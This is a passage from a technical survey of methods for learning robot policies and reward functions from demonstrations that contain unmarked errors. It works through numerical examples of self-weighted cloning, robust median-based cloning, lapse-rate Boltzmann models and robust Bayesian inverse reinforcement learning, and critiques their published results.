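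Weighting can also suppress rare but correct actions. In the jammed-gripper example, suppose good operators always back off and poor ones do so half the time. Backing off is correct, but its confidence is only $0.0009/0.0019$, or 0.47, because good operators are seldom in that state. This is tolerable if the scores are accurate, because pushing on then has a confidence of 0 and a clone that learns anything about that state learns to back off. If the trusted set is small and never includes a jam, both actions get the same minimum weight, and the clone copies whatever the operators did most often.

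*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) argues that weighting demonstrations by their closeness to expert data can waste many good ones. It proposes weighting by *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the current policy would do in the same state. Backing off from a jam has a high advantage even though jams are bad. Several methods from 2026 follow a similar principle. *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) judges short sequences of actions with a critic, a network that predicts future outcomes. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also weights short sequences instead of relying on the outcome of the whole run.

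*AWLS* (2026) tested advantage weights on a simulated robot hand, using expert runs with enough added noise to cut the expert's success rate from nearly 100% to below 20%. Every method, including advantage weighting, got worse as the noisy share of the data grew. The advantage-weighted policy still outperformed plain cloning, which reproduced both the clean and the noisy movements.

Finally, uneven weights leave a learner with less data than it appears to have. A standard estimate of the effective number of samples is

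$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the 240 pairs with weights of 2.7 and 0.3, the effective number is 110. With calibrated scores, it can't fall below $\alpha n$, or 80 here, because no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$. Weights from a discriminator have no such bound. A common formula is $d/(1-d)$, which is 1 when $d$ is 0.5 and 99 when $d$ is 0.99. If 239 pairs have the first weight and one has the second, the effective number drops from 240 to 11, and that one pair has 29% of the total weight. Neighboring steps in a run also resemble each other, so the true effective number is usually even lower.

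DWBC's limits on $d$ prevent such extremes, but they also leave some weight on pairs that should have none. Yoon and Seo's extra training term addresses the cause of the same instability. With any method, computing $n_{\text{eff}}$ takes one line of code, and a very low value indicates that a few scores determine what the policy learns.

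## Learning a policy when the errors are unmarked

Weighting methods need some outside knowledge of quality, such as scores, a ranking or a set of trusted demonstrations. A team that has only the recordings must instead make an assumption, usually that good behavior makes up most of the data. A related assumption is that errors vary more than good behavior does, because skilled operators act alike.

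One of the two assumptions can hold when the other fails. Suppose ten operators reach the same state. Four correctly move the gripper forward, and the other six each make a different mistake. Forward is then a minority of the data but still the most common action. If the six instead all aim a centimeter too far left, the error is both consistent and in the majority, so neither assumption holds.

### Self-weighted cloning

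Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, use a clone's own predictions to decide which samples to trust. They train an ordinary clone, then train a new one with each sample's loss multiplied by the probability that the old clone gave to the recorded action. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a|s)\big].$$

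The new clone then becomes the old one, and the process repeats.

In a single state with a few possible actions, where action $a$ makes up a share $p(a)$ of the data, a flexible clone learns probabilities proportional to $p(a)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a)$. The first round is plain cloning and gives $p(a)$. The probabilities are proportional to $p(a)^2$ after the second round and to $p(a)^5$ after the fifth, where Sasaki and Yamashina stop, so the most common action becomes more probable with each round.

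The table applies this to four states, each with one right and one wrong action. The two jam cases use the earlier data set, in which good operators supplied 90% of all the data but only 31% of the data recorded while the gripper was jammed against the table. Good operators always back off from a jam.

| State | Wrong action: share of data | After round 2 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional slip | 2% | 0.04% | under 0.000001% |
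| Jam, poor operators push on half the time | 34% | 22% | 4% |
| Shared aiming error | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| Jam, poor operators always push on | 69% | 83% | 98% |

Self-weighting favors the action that is most common in each state. It therefore nearly eliminates the isolated slip, but in the last case it nearly eliminates the correct action, backing off, even though 90% of the whole data set is good.

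The correction can be even faster with continuous actions. The earlier example had 98 commands of 1 mm forward and two slips of 20 mm backward. A clone that fits a Gaussian distribution to them has a mean of 0.58 mm and a standard deviation of 2.9 mm. The slips are seven standard deviations from the mean, so their weight in the next round is practically zero and the mean rises to 1.00 mm.

However, when actions are continuous, a minority of errors can still form the highest peak in the distribution of actions. This can happen when the expert's commands vary a little but the error is always the same number. Sasaki and Yamashina acknowledge that their method can converge on such a peak. In their tests, it did worse when the erroneous action was always zero than when the errors were random.

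Their full method trains five policies, each on a different fifth of the data, and averages their probabilities. Four of the five policies haven't seen any given sample, so an error is less likely to gain weight just because one policy memorized it. By their count, training five policies over five rounds takes 25 times as much computation as plain cloning.

They tested it on four simulated walking and running tasks, using a trained expert that took a wrong action with a fixed probability at every step. The simulator executed the wrong actions, so they changed the states that followed. The table gives the average return over the four tasks with 50,000 random-error samples, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

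| | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Self-weighted cloning | 0.37 | 0.75 |

Averaging several policies produces a good part of the improvement, but self-weighting helps in both columns. The 0.75 is an average of widely varying scores, from about 1.0 on Ant and HalfCheetah to 0.57 on Hopper and 0.36 on Walker2d. In a test with 30% random actions, the self-weighted policies reached the expert's level when given more data, while an ensemble of plain clones hardly improved.

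Another test pooled equal amounts of data from 20 experts whose error rates ran from 5% to 100%. On average, 52.5% of the actions were random, yet self-weighted cloning matched the expert on all three tasks. The random errors were spread over the whole range of actions, so the expert's choice was still the most common one in the states that mattered. Plain GAIL scored no higher than 0.11 on the same data. 2IWIL also matched the expert, and IC-GAIL scored between 0.63 and 1.23. It is unclear which confidence labels those two methods received, because the researchers describe giving a confidence of 1 only to demonstrations with no errors, and the list of error rates doesn't include zero.

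### Robust Behavior Cloning

Self-weighting has no guarantee that the first clone will lead to the right weights. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* that if outliers get a high weight in one round, the next round amplifies them, and that a correct but hard-to-predict sample can lose its weight. Their alternative, Robust Behavior Cloning, uses the worst-case model from robust statistics, where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of state-action pairs that are contaminated.

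Plain cloning minimizes the average loss, and a single extreme sample can move an average any distance. A median is much harder to move. Robust Behavior Cloning divides the $N$ samples at random into $M$ batches of size $b$ and computes each batch's average loss:

$$\ell_j(\pi) = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i\in B_j} \log \pi(a_i|s_i).$$

One could simply look for the policy with the lowest median batch loss. Liu and colleagues instead compare every candidate policy $\pi$ with a rival $\pi'$ on the same batches:

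$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi'}\;\operatorname*{median}_{1\le j\le M}\big(\ell_j(\pi)-\ell_j(\pi')\big).$$

The difference is positive when the rival fits a batch better than $\pi$ does. The inner step searches for the rival with the largest advantage over $\pi$ on the median batch, and the outer step searches for the policy whose strongest rival has the smallest advantage. Hard-to-predict actions raise both losses, so subtracting one from the other mostly removes the effect of difficulty.

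Suppose a dataset contains 30 commands recorded in one state, of which 27 are 1 mm forward and three are slips of 20 mm backward. Under squared error, a policy that outputs the mean command, −1.1 mm, has an average loss of 39.7, while one that outputs the intended 1 mm has an average loss of 44.1. If the commands are divided into ten batches of three, at least seven batches contain no slips. On each of those, the 1 mm policy has a loss of 0 and the mean policy has a loss of 4.41. The median across batches of the 1 mm policy's loss minus the mean policy's loss is therefore −4.41, which favors the 1 mm policy. No other policy can have a lower loss on a clean batch either, because the 1 mm policy's loss there is already 0.

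This works only if clean batches outnumber spoiled ones, which is why Liu and colleagues require

$$b \le \frac{1}{3\epsilon}.$$

This gives $N/b \ge 3\epsilon N$ batches. Each of the $\epsilon N$ corrupted samples can spoil at most one batch, so at least two thirds of the batches are clean whatever the adversary does.

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the largest allowed batch has three samples. A random batch is clean with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and at least 70% of batches are clean in the worst case. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the limit on the batch size $b$ is 1.67, so each batch can hold only one sample. With two samples per batch, at least 60% of batches would be clean, but the proof uses a bound of two thirds. Above $\epsilon = 1/3$, the limit falls below 1 and no batch size satisfies it. Liu and colleagues state their theorem for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5, but its condition requires $\epsilon$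 to be at most $1/3$.

Finding the exact solution is impractical for a neural network, so the algorithm instead reshuffles the batches at every step, finds the batch with the median difference, and uses it to improve both policies, each against the other. To save time, Liu and colleagues also use several batches near the median. The method took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as plain cloning on clean data to reach 95% of the expert's return.

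### What the guarantee covers

The theorem bounds the distance between the learned policy and the expert's policy $\pi_E$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. With high probability,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_E}}\big\lVert \hat\pi(\cdot|s)-\pi_E(\cdot|s)\big\rVert_{\text{TV}}^2 = O\!\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}+\tau\right).$$

The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any set of actions. $\Pi$ is a finite list of candidate policies that must include the expert's, and $\delta$ sets the chance that the bound fails. The first term is the same as for plain cloning on clean data and shrinks as $N$ grows. The second term, $\tau$, is the value of the objective when training ends. Liu and colleagues say that it contains a part proportional to $\epsilon$ and a part due to imperfect optimization, neither of which goes away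 with more data.

A second theorem bounds the loss in return by $\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ times the square root of the same expression. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of at most 1 per step, the return is at most 100 and the multiplier is 10,000. Ignoring constants, the bound is informative only if the expression is below 0.0001. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is close to it, the theorem gives no useful guarantee about return.

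The first theorem also appears too strong as stated, because the computed objective can be zero when the policy is wrong. Suppose the grasp takes up 10% of the steps in the block task, all the data is correct and $b$ is 3. One candidate policy matches the expert everywhere, and the other gets only the grasp wrong. Since 72.9% of the batches contain no grasp step, the two policies tie on those batches and the median difference is 0. If they are the only candidates, the method may choose the wrong one with $\tau = 0$, and more data will not correct this. The printed proof takes a factor of $N/b$ outside an expected exponential, which isn't valid in general. Adding a separate term of order $\epsilon$ to the bound would cover this example.

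Some error of that order is unavoidable, because an adversary who can alter 10% of the data could alter every grasp. But in the example, the median ignores the grasp even without an adversary. It can ignore any stage that takes up less than about 20% of the steps at $b = 3$, or less than half at $b = 1$. The practical algorithm is probably less prone to this, since two neural networks rarely tie exactly.

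### Altered recordings and real crashes

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four walking and running tasks (Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Ant) in PyBullet, another physics simulator. They recorded 60,000 samples from a trained expert and replaced the actions in a randomly chosen 0 to 20% of them. In one version, they set the new actions to the extremes of the allowed range, and in the other, they drew them at random from within it.

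Plain cloning got much worse as the corrupted share rose. Robust Behavior Cloning stayed close to the expert's return up to 20% corruption, and it matched or beat self-weighted cloning. With 15% of the actions corrupted and sample sizes from 5,000 to 80,000, plain cloning never reached the expert's level, while the robust version did about as well as cloning clean data, even with small samples.

These results are good, but they cover a narrow kind of error. The researchers changed the actions after the recording, so the expert never experienced the consequences and every recorded state is one that a good policy visits. The changes are a fair imitation of a recording fault that scrambles isolated commands. Walking also repeats the same few movements hundreds of times, so the data contain many similar clean steps for every corrupted one, and no essential stage is rare.

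When a run crashes, errors come one after another and change the states that follow. Suppose 10% of runs end with the arm knocking the block off the table and waving about for the last fifth of the run. Those steps are only 2% of the data, so the batch condition allows $b$ up to 16. But every action recorded in the states after the block falls comes from a failed run, so those states have no majority of good actions for a median or a self-weighted clone to find.

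This matters less if the learned policy never knocks the block off. The more important states are those just before the crash, where some operators turned away in time and others didn't. If most of them turned away, both methods should favor turning away. If avoiding the crash is hard enough that most operators fail, self-weighting will favor the failure, and the median may ignore these states altogether because they make up so little of the data.

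The errors in Sasaki and Yamashina's tests are somewhat more realistic because the wrong actions took effect. But errors were equally likely in every state, whereas human errors tend to concentrate in particular states. Sasaki and Yamashina note that real-world error rates often depend on the state, and leave that case to future work.

### RIL-Co and a comparison that is hard to interpret

A third approach lets the learner practice the task, as GAIL does. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) introduces RIL-Co, which assumes that expert data makes up more than half of the demonstrations. Like GAIL, it trains a classifier to separate the demonstrations from the policy's behavior, but it uses a *symmetric* loss, for which

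$$\ell(z)+\ell(-z)=c$$

for every classifier output $z$. If the same bad behavior appears in equal amounts on both sides of the classifier, its two losses add up to a constant and no longer affect training. IC-GAIL needs confidence scores to put bad behavior on the policy's side. RIL-Co instead picks out demonstrated pairs that look non-expert to a classifier. It trains two classifiers on separate halves of the demonstrations, and each labels data for the other, which makes it less likely that a classifier will reinforce its own mistakes.

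A later comparison seems to count heavily against both methods. In *RILe*, Albaba, Christen and colleagues (2024) present an imitation method in which one network learns to reward another as it trains. They tested it on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body and one of the harder MuJoCo tasks, and added Gaussian noise to the expert's recorded actions or states. The table shows returns.

| | RILe | GAIL | AIRL | RIL-Co | IC-GAIL |
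|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 5,928 | 5,709 | 5,623 | 576 | 610 |
| Action noise 0.2 | 5,280 | 5,275 | 4,869 | 491 | 601 |
| Action noise 0.5 | 5,154 | 902 | 4,589 | 493 | 568 |
| State noise 0.5 | 5,205 | 917 | 4,780 | 501 | 591 |

On Humanoid with perfect data, the two methods built for imperfect data scored about a tenth as much as plain GAIL. Their scores barely fell as the noise rose, but the table can't show how robust they are because they never learned the task. In this setup, plain GAIL outscored both at every noise level, even after its own score collapsed.

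Poor tuning is a likely explanation. Albaba and colleagues list the settings they searched for RILe, GAIL, AIRL and IQ-Learn, another baseline, but none for RIL-Co or IC-GAIL. They also report that they couldn't reproduce IQ-Learn's published results, and it scored 327 here. Each method was apparently trained only once, so GAIL's drop from 5,275 to 902 might be due to one failed run, especially as AIRL, a closely related method, stayed above 4,500.

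The noise is also unsuitable for RIL-Co, because adding Gaussian noise to the recordings makes every pair slightly wrong and leaves no clean majority to find. An ordinary learner can average out small errors with a mean of zero.

These methods did better in other comparisons. IC-GAIL came close to the expert or exceeded it on two of the three tasks in Sasaki and Yamashina's test, where plain GAIL failed. *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) compared RIL-Co and 2IWIL with the more recent CAIL on small sets of imperfect demonstrations and found no task on which CAIL beat them. RIL-Co's own experiments do match the RILe table in one respect, since GAIL tended to do better when the data was clean. A robust method could plausibly lose some performance on clean data, but a tenfold loss looks more like a failure to train.

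### When good behavior is not the majority

*Good Better Best* (2023) tested RIL-Co in cases where its assumption is false. When expert data made up only 14% or 5% of the demonstrations, RIL-Co became less stable and performed worse, as did the rival method that the paper proposes.

When errors are unmarked, a learner can use a small set of trusted demonstrations. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) reports better returns than plain cloning when 20% to 100% of the training data is contaminated. The method can do this because it also uses a clean reference set containing 20% of the expert trajectories, which amounts to marking some of the data.

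Knowing who recorded each demonstration can also replace the majority assumption. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that all demonstrators mix the same good behavior with the same bad behavior, but in different proportions. Suppose one demonstrator is good 15% of the time and another 5%, and both record the same amount of data. Good pairs come from the first demonstrator three times as often as from the second, while bad pairs come slightly more often from the second. A classifier trained to predict who produced each pair therefore learns something about quality, even though at least 85% of each person's data is bad.

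The classifier can separate the two kinds of behavior but can't identify which is good. The data would look the same if the demonstrators were good 85% and 95% of the time and the good and bad labels were swapped. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert about a few samples, and report that one can be enough. They then train the policy by having it attempt the task, with the estimated quality as its reward.

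Their comparison, the most recent to include RIL-Co, also covers plain cloning, GAIL and two methods for demonstrators of mixed skill. The new method did better than these baselines both when the share of good data from each demonstrator ranged from 10% to 90% and when it ranged from 5% to 15%. It performed about as well as methods trained on only the good data. But if all the demonstrators are equally skilled, their identities don't help separate good data from bad. The method also assumes that demonstrators share the same bad behavior, which is a strong assumption because one novice may crash while another hesitates.

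Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume instead that the intended action was close to the recorded one. Their method, Counter-BC, considers all actions within a radius $\Delta$ of each recorded action and looks for a policy that stays within those ranges while acting confidently in every state. If operators hit an air-hockey puck slightly left or right of center, a policy that always hits the center may explain all the recordings. Counter-BC can recover behavior that weighting can't, because it doesn't need anyone to have demonstrated the exact action.

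In simulations with several kinds of noise, Counter-BC generally did better than plain and self-weighted cloning, and it also learned more effective policies from the demonstrations of 20 people. A larger $\Delta$ allows for clumsier operators but lets the policy move further from what they did. If a slip is larger than $\Delta$, the intended action falls outside the range the method considers. Demonstrations that share an offset already fit a simple, confident policy, so the method's objective does not favor correcting it.

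## Inferring a reward when the errors are unmarked

A cloning method can copy an operator's actions without any account of why the operator chose them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs such an account, and most methods use the Boltzmann model. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of an action, meaning the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. The model gives each action the probability

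$$P(a|s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

The precision $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. With two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$, the person picks the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^{\beta\Delta})$. IRL then looks for a reward that makes the recorded actions likely.

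### What one slip does

Suppose an operator repeatedly steers a robot arm carrying a block past a stack of ten cups, each time going either around the stack or into it. Each broken cup lowers the reward by 1, so hitting the stack lowers it by 10. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the operator hits the stack about once in 22,000 passes.

Real operators also lapse. Suppose that on 4% of passes the operator isn't paying attention and steers at random. Half of those passes turn out right anyway, so about 2% of all choices are wrong. A Boltzmann fit to this record infers a gap of

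$$\ln\frac{0.98}{0.02} = 3.9.$$

A single slip in 50 passes has the same effect. That record is 164 times as likely under a gap of 3.9 as under the true gap of 10. The 49 correct choices slightly favor the larger gap, but the slip outweighs them because it is almost impossible under the Boltzmann model with a gap of 10.

The damage is greatest when the stakes are high. The table fits each gap separately, with the same 4% lapse rate.

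| True gap | Wrong choices | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.8% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 3.7% | 3.25 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 3.89 |
| 100 | 2.0% | 3.89 |

The inferred reward captures minor preferences almost accurately but makes a disaster look only mildly bad, so a robot that plans with it can take too much risk. Suppose a shortcut past ten cups saves time worth 1, and hitting the cups loses 10. The shortcut is worth taking only if the chance of hitting them is below 10%. If the inferred loss is 3.9, the robot would accept a chance of up to 26%, and it would accept the same risk with a hundred cups.

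Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove two results on how much a wrong model of the demonstrator can distort the inferred reward. First, when actions are continuous, there is always some demonstrator whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose reward the method gets badly wrong. The proof changes the demonstrator's behavior at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Second, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the error in the model. In simulations with several biases, and with data from people playing a lunar-landing game, small model errors produced only small reward errors.

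Lapses don't meet that condition, which requires the log-probability of each action to curve downward as the reward parameters change. With lapses, the probability of hitting the cups stops falling at 2% however large the gap becomes, so the curve flattens out. Hong and colleagues measure model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a person's real choices and the model's predictions. In the ten-cup example, the divergence between the operator's choices and the Boltzmann model is only 0.10, but the inferred gap is still wrong by 6.1.

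*Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator harmed reward inference far more than the demonstrator's irrationality did when the method modeled that irrationality correctly. The experiments used random decision problems and a simulated driving task.

### Why a lower precision doesn't fix it

An obvious remedy is to estimate the precision $\beta$ from the data instead of fixing it. Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a single precision for the whole data set along with the reward. In grid worlds, where a simulated agent moves between squares, their method did better than one with a fixed precision when the demonstrators chose at random among nearly optimal actions. When the demonstrators planned only a few steps ahead, the learned policies were no better than the demonstrators. Choi and Kim explain that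 a single level of suboptimality can't describe someone who plans well up to a horizon and badly beyond it.

A single precision can't describe lapses either, in which an operator who is usually careful about even small costs occasionally accepts a large one. Suppose half the passes go by ten cups and half by a single cup, and the method correctly assumes that cost is proportional to the number of cups. The operator chooses wrongly in 2.0% of the ten-cup passes and 27.8% of the one-cup passes. The best single value for the product of precision and cost per cup is 0.47, less than half the true value of 1. It predicts too few errors with ten cups (0.9%) and too many with one cup (39%).

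If the precision $\beta$ has to be fixed in advance, a slightly low guess is probably safer. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested wrong values of $\beta$ in grid worlds, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality generally did less harm than overestimating it. This fits the slip calculation, since a higher precision makes every slip more surprising and gives it more influence on the inferred reward.

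### Adding a lapse rate

A better repair is to put the lapses into the model. With lapse rate $\epsilon$ and $|A|$ available actions, the probability of an action becomes

$$P(a|s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}} + \frac{\epsilon}{|A|}.$$

The second term gives every action a minimum probability. With $\epsilon = 0.04$ and two actions, that minimum is 2%, so one slip can no longer greatly reduce the inferred penalty for breaking ten cups. The probability that a collision was a lapse also depends on the stakes. It is 99.8% for a collision with ten cups but 7% for a collision with one, because an operator who cares little about one cup will often hit it without a lapse.

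*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a robot's task from a few demonstrations by checking whether each one reaches a candidate goal. A demonstration that comes close but fails has zero probability under that goal. This makes inference much faster, but the method can never infer a task that none of the demonstrations completed.

The lapse rate comes from psychophysics, where researchers measure how well people detect faint sights and sounds. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, describe a lapse as a response that doesn't depend on the stimulus. A person choosing between two options who lapses 5% of the time averages at most 97.5% correct, however easy the task. Trained adults rarely lapse that often. In an earlier study, 350 schoolchildren got 19% of deliberately easy trials wrong. Assuming a 4% rate for a trained robot operator therefore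 seems reasonable, though a novice's could be much higher.

The lapse rate is hard to estimate from one kind of situation, because one error rate can't determine both the lapse rate and the gap. For the record with one collision in 50 passes by ten cups, a gap of 3.9 with no lapses fits practically as well as a gap of 10 or 100 with a 4% lapse rate.

Varying the stakes can separate them. If the error rate is 2.0% at ten cups and 27.8% at one cup, the ten-cup rate is the floor, so $\epsilon$ is about 0.04. Removing the lapses from the one-cup passes leaves an error rate of $(0.278-0.02)/0.96 = 0.269$, which corresponds to a gap of 1. If cost is proportional to the number of cups, the gap at ten cups is 10.

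The last step relies on the assumption that links the two situations. Without it, the data would show only that ten cups matter a lot, because nearly any larger gap predicts the same choices once the error rate reaches the floor. The lapse model prevents the method from inferring that the gap is small, but the gap's size can be estimated only from a prior or from features shared with other situations.

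Some situations also have to be easy enough to reveal the floor on the error rate. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts an error as a lapse only if it would persist however clear the stimulus became. Errors on an experiment's easiest trials may not qualify, since they can also come from poor perception or too narrow a range of stimuli. Similarly, an operator who misses the easiest block on the table may simply have a bad view of it.

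In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) designed their data collection with this problem in mind. They had language models play games that pit self-interest against shared benefits, and fitted preferences and lapse rate together. Their model also allows for short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last action. For each game they used 500 scenarios with different stakes and repeated 100 of them ten times to see how much choices vary when nothing else changes. Doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling the precision, so they fixed the overall size of the preference weights. The joint model predicted held-out choices better than more restricted versions.

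The mixture above assumes that a lapse is equally likely to produce any action, but a misclick usually lands near the intended target. Suppose a screen has ten buttons, and 96% of clicks land on the correct one and 4% on the one next to it. If lapses were spread evenly, some would land on the other eight buttons. Because those buttons get no clicks, the fitted lapse rate is near zero, and the neighboring button's inferred reward is only $\ln(0.96/0.04) = 3.2$ below the correct button's, as if the user only mildly disliked it. For misclicks, the second term of the mixture should give more probability to buttons near the intended one.

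### Robust Bayesian IRL

The lapse mixture treats each choice as either deliberate or random. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, allow for degrees in between. They give each recorded action its own reliability $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, in place of a common precision:

$$P(a|s,\alpha) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q(s,a')}}.$$

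(This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the optimal share of a data set.) The model is the ordinary Boltzmann model at $\alpha = 1$ and a pure lapse at $\alpha = 0$. The lapse mixture is the special case in which $\alpha$ can only be 0 or 1.

Nobody has marked the reliabilities, so the method has to infer them, and for that it needs a prior. Zheng and colleagues assume that most actions are almost fully reliable and a few are very unreliable. The prior should therefore favor values near 1 without making values near 0 too costly. They found no well-known distribution on the range from 0 to 1 with this shape, so they write

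$$\alpha = e^{-\gamma^2}$$

and put the prior on $\gamma$, which here is not the discount factor. A $\gamma$ of 0 means full reliability, and a large positive or negative $\gamma$ means almost none. The prior is a Laplace distribution, with density $\frac{\lambda}{2}e^{-\lambda|\gamma|}$, which has a sharp peak at 0 and long tails.

The method then alternates between reliabilities and rewards:

1. Start with a guess at the reward and compute the value of every action under it.
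2. For each recorded action, combine the prior with the probability of that action to estimate its reliability.
3. Estimate the reward again, with less reliable actions counting for less.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the reward settles.

Because neither estimate has a simple formula, the method approximates the reliabilities by sampling and finds the reward with a random walk through possible reward functions. In the tests, the sampling took fewer than 80 samples per estimate on average.

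Suppose the current reward gives a gap of 4 between two actions, which is about what a first Boltzmann fit finds when 2% of choices are wrong. A wrong choice then has a probability of 0.018 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.40 at $\alpha = 0.1$, or 22 times as high. To reach $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma$ has to be about $\pm 1.52$, where the Laplace density is about a tenth of its peak if $\lambda$ is 1.5. The gain in probability outweighs the reduction in prior density, so $\alpha = 0.1$ explains the wrong choice better than $\alpha = 1$.

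A Gaussian prior penalizes large values of $\gamma$ more heavily because its penalty grows with the square of $\gamma$. If it has the same height at 0, its density at 1.52 is only 1/58 of its peak, which more than cancels the 22-fold gain. The table gives the reliability under each prior, averaged over all values of $\gamma$.

| Choice, with a gap of 4 | Laplace prior | Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
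| Wrong | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Right | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Under the Gaussian prior, the wrong choice keeps more than half of full reliability and continues to pull the reward estimate toward the error. Under the Laplace prior, it loses most of its influence, so the next reward estimate has a larger gap. The larger gap makes the wrong choice look even less reliable, and the gap can then grow again.

Like self-weighted and median-based cloning, the method needs most of the demonstrations to be correct. If most operators make the same error, the first inferred reward favors that error, and the method assigns low reliabilities to the correct actions.

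### Grid worlds and taxis

Zheng and colleagues compared their method with plain Bayesian IRL and with a version that uses the Gaussian prior. The first test used grid worlds in which every square has a random penalty and the agent tries to reach an exit with a low total penalty. The simulated agents chose actions using the formula that the method assumes. Their reliability averaged 0.9 in 90% of the trajectories and 0.1 in the other 10%.

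The methods were compared on four measures. The first two were the squared error between the learned and true rewards, and how well the learned reward ranked the actions in each state. The other two concerned detection: the ratio of the average reliability in sound trajectories to that in anomalous ones, and the AUROC for telling the two kinds apart. The Laplace version did best on all four measures, and plain Bayesian IRL did poorly on all of them.

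This test favors the method because the simulated errors follow the method's own error model. Errors were also less likely when the actions differed more in value. When two actions differ in value by 10, an agent with a reliability of 0.1 still picks the better one 73% of the time.

The second test used over 3,000 taxi trajectories from Shenzhen, on about 500 road segments, to learn how much drivers want to avoid each segment. This could help recommend routes. Of the training trajectories, 90% came from taxis carrying passengers. The other 10% were anomalous and came from vacant taxis or from drivers whom people had labeled as making obvious detours.

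The true road costs are unknown, so the researchers measured how well each learned reward predicted drivers' choices in held-out trips with passengers. Under the Laplace version, the negative log-likelihood of these trips clustered around 0.04, so it assigned an average probability of about 96% to the road the driver took. The other two methods did significantly worse. The Laplace version was also better at identifying vacant taxis in data from four different days.

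These results are good evidence that the method can set aside a minority of drivers who behave differently. It correctly treats the routes of vacant taxis and detours taken to raise the fare as irrelevant to the cost of a passenger trip. The results are weaker evidence about slips, because neither kind of driver did anything unintended. The driver of a vacant taxi is looking for the next passenger, so the route is probably a sensible way to pursue that goal, and a driver who takes a detour to raise the fare does so on purpose.

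In the grid-world test, the researchers also gave every action in a trajectory the same reliability, which made anomalous trajectories easier to detect. They describe no separate setup for the taxi data. A single reliability for the whole trajectory can't pick out one misclick in an otherwise good run. The model allows a separate reliability for each action, but these results don't show how well that works for isolated mistakes.

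### Reliability by person or by feature

Reliability can also vary by demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) uses unlabeled data of mixed quality to learn each demonstrator's precision and the error in how they perceive the reward. The perception error can represent an operator who consistently overrates speed, which random noise would not explain. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the task its own precision because people may attend to some features and neglect others. When the robot asks for new demonstrations that focus on a neglected feature, it fits separate precisions to the old and new sets but assumes the same reward for both.

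These models need some variation between demonstrators or between sets, so an error that everyone shares remains a problem. Perdikis's bachelor's thesis, *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards* (2023), found a similar pattern on a 5-by-5 grid. A standard IRL method tolerated some random actions and some badly flawed trajectories but was more vulnerable when all 200 demonstrations had the same distorted choices in the same states.

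### Keeping every reward that fits

All of these methods assume a formula for how people make errors. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only a limit on how much the errors cost. For each demonstrator $k$, somebody declares a bound $b_k$ on how far that person's return falls below the best possible return. The method keeps every reward that is consistent with all the bounds:

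$$\mathcal{R} = \Big\{\, r : \max_{d}\, r^\top d - r^\top d_k \le b_k \ \text{ for every } k \Big\}.$$

Here $d_k$ is the demonstrator's normalized occupancy measure, so $r^\top d_k$ is a normalized return. The maximum is over the occupancy measures of all policies. Rewards must be nonnegative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. Otherwise, shrinking the reward would be enough to satisfy the bounds.

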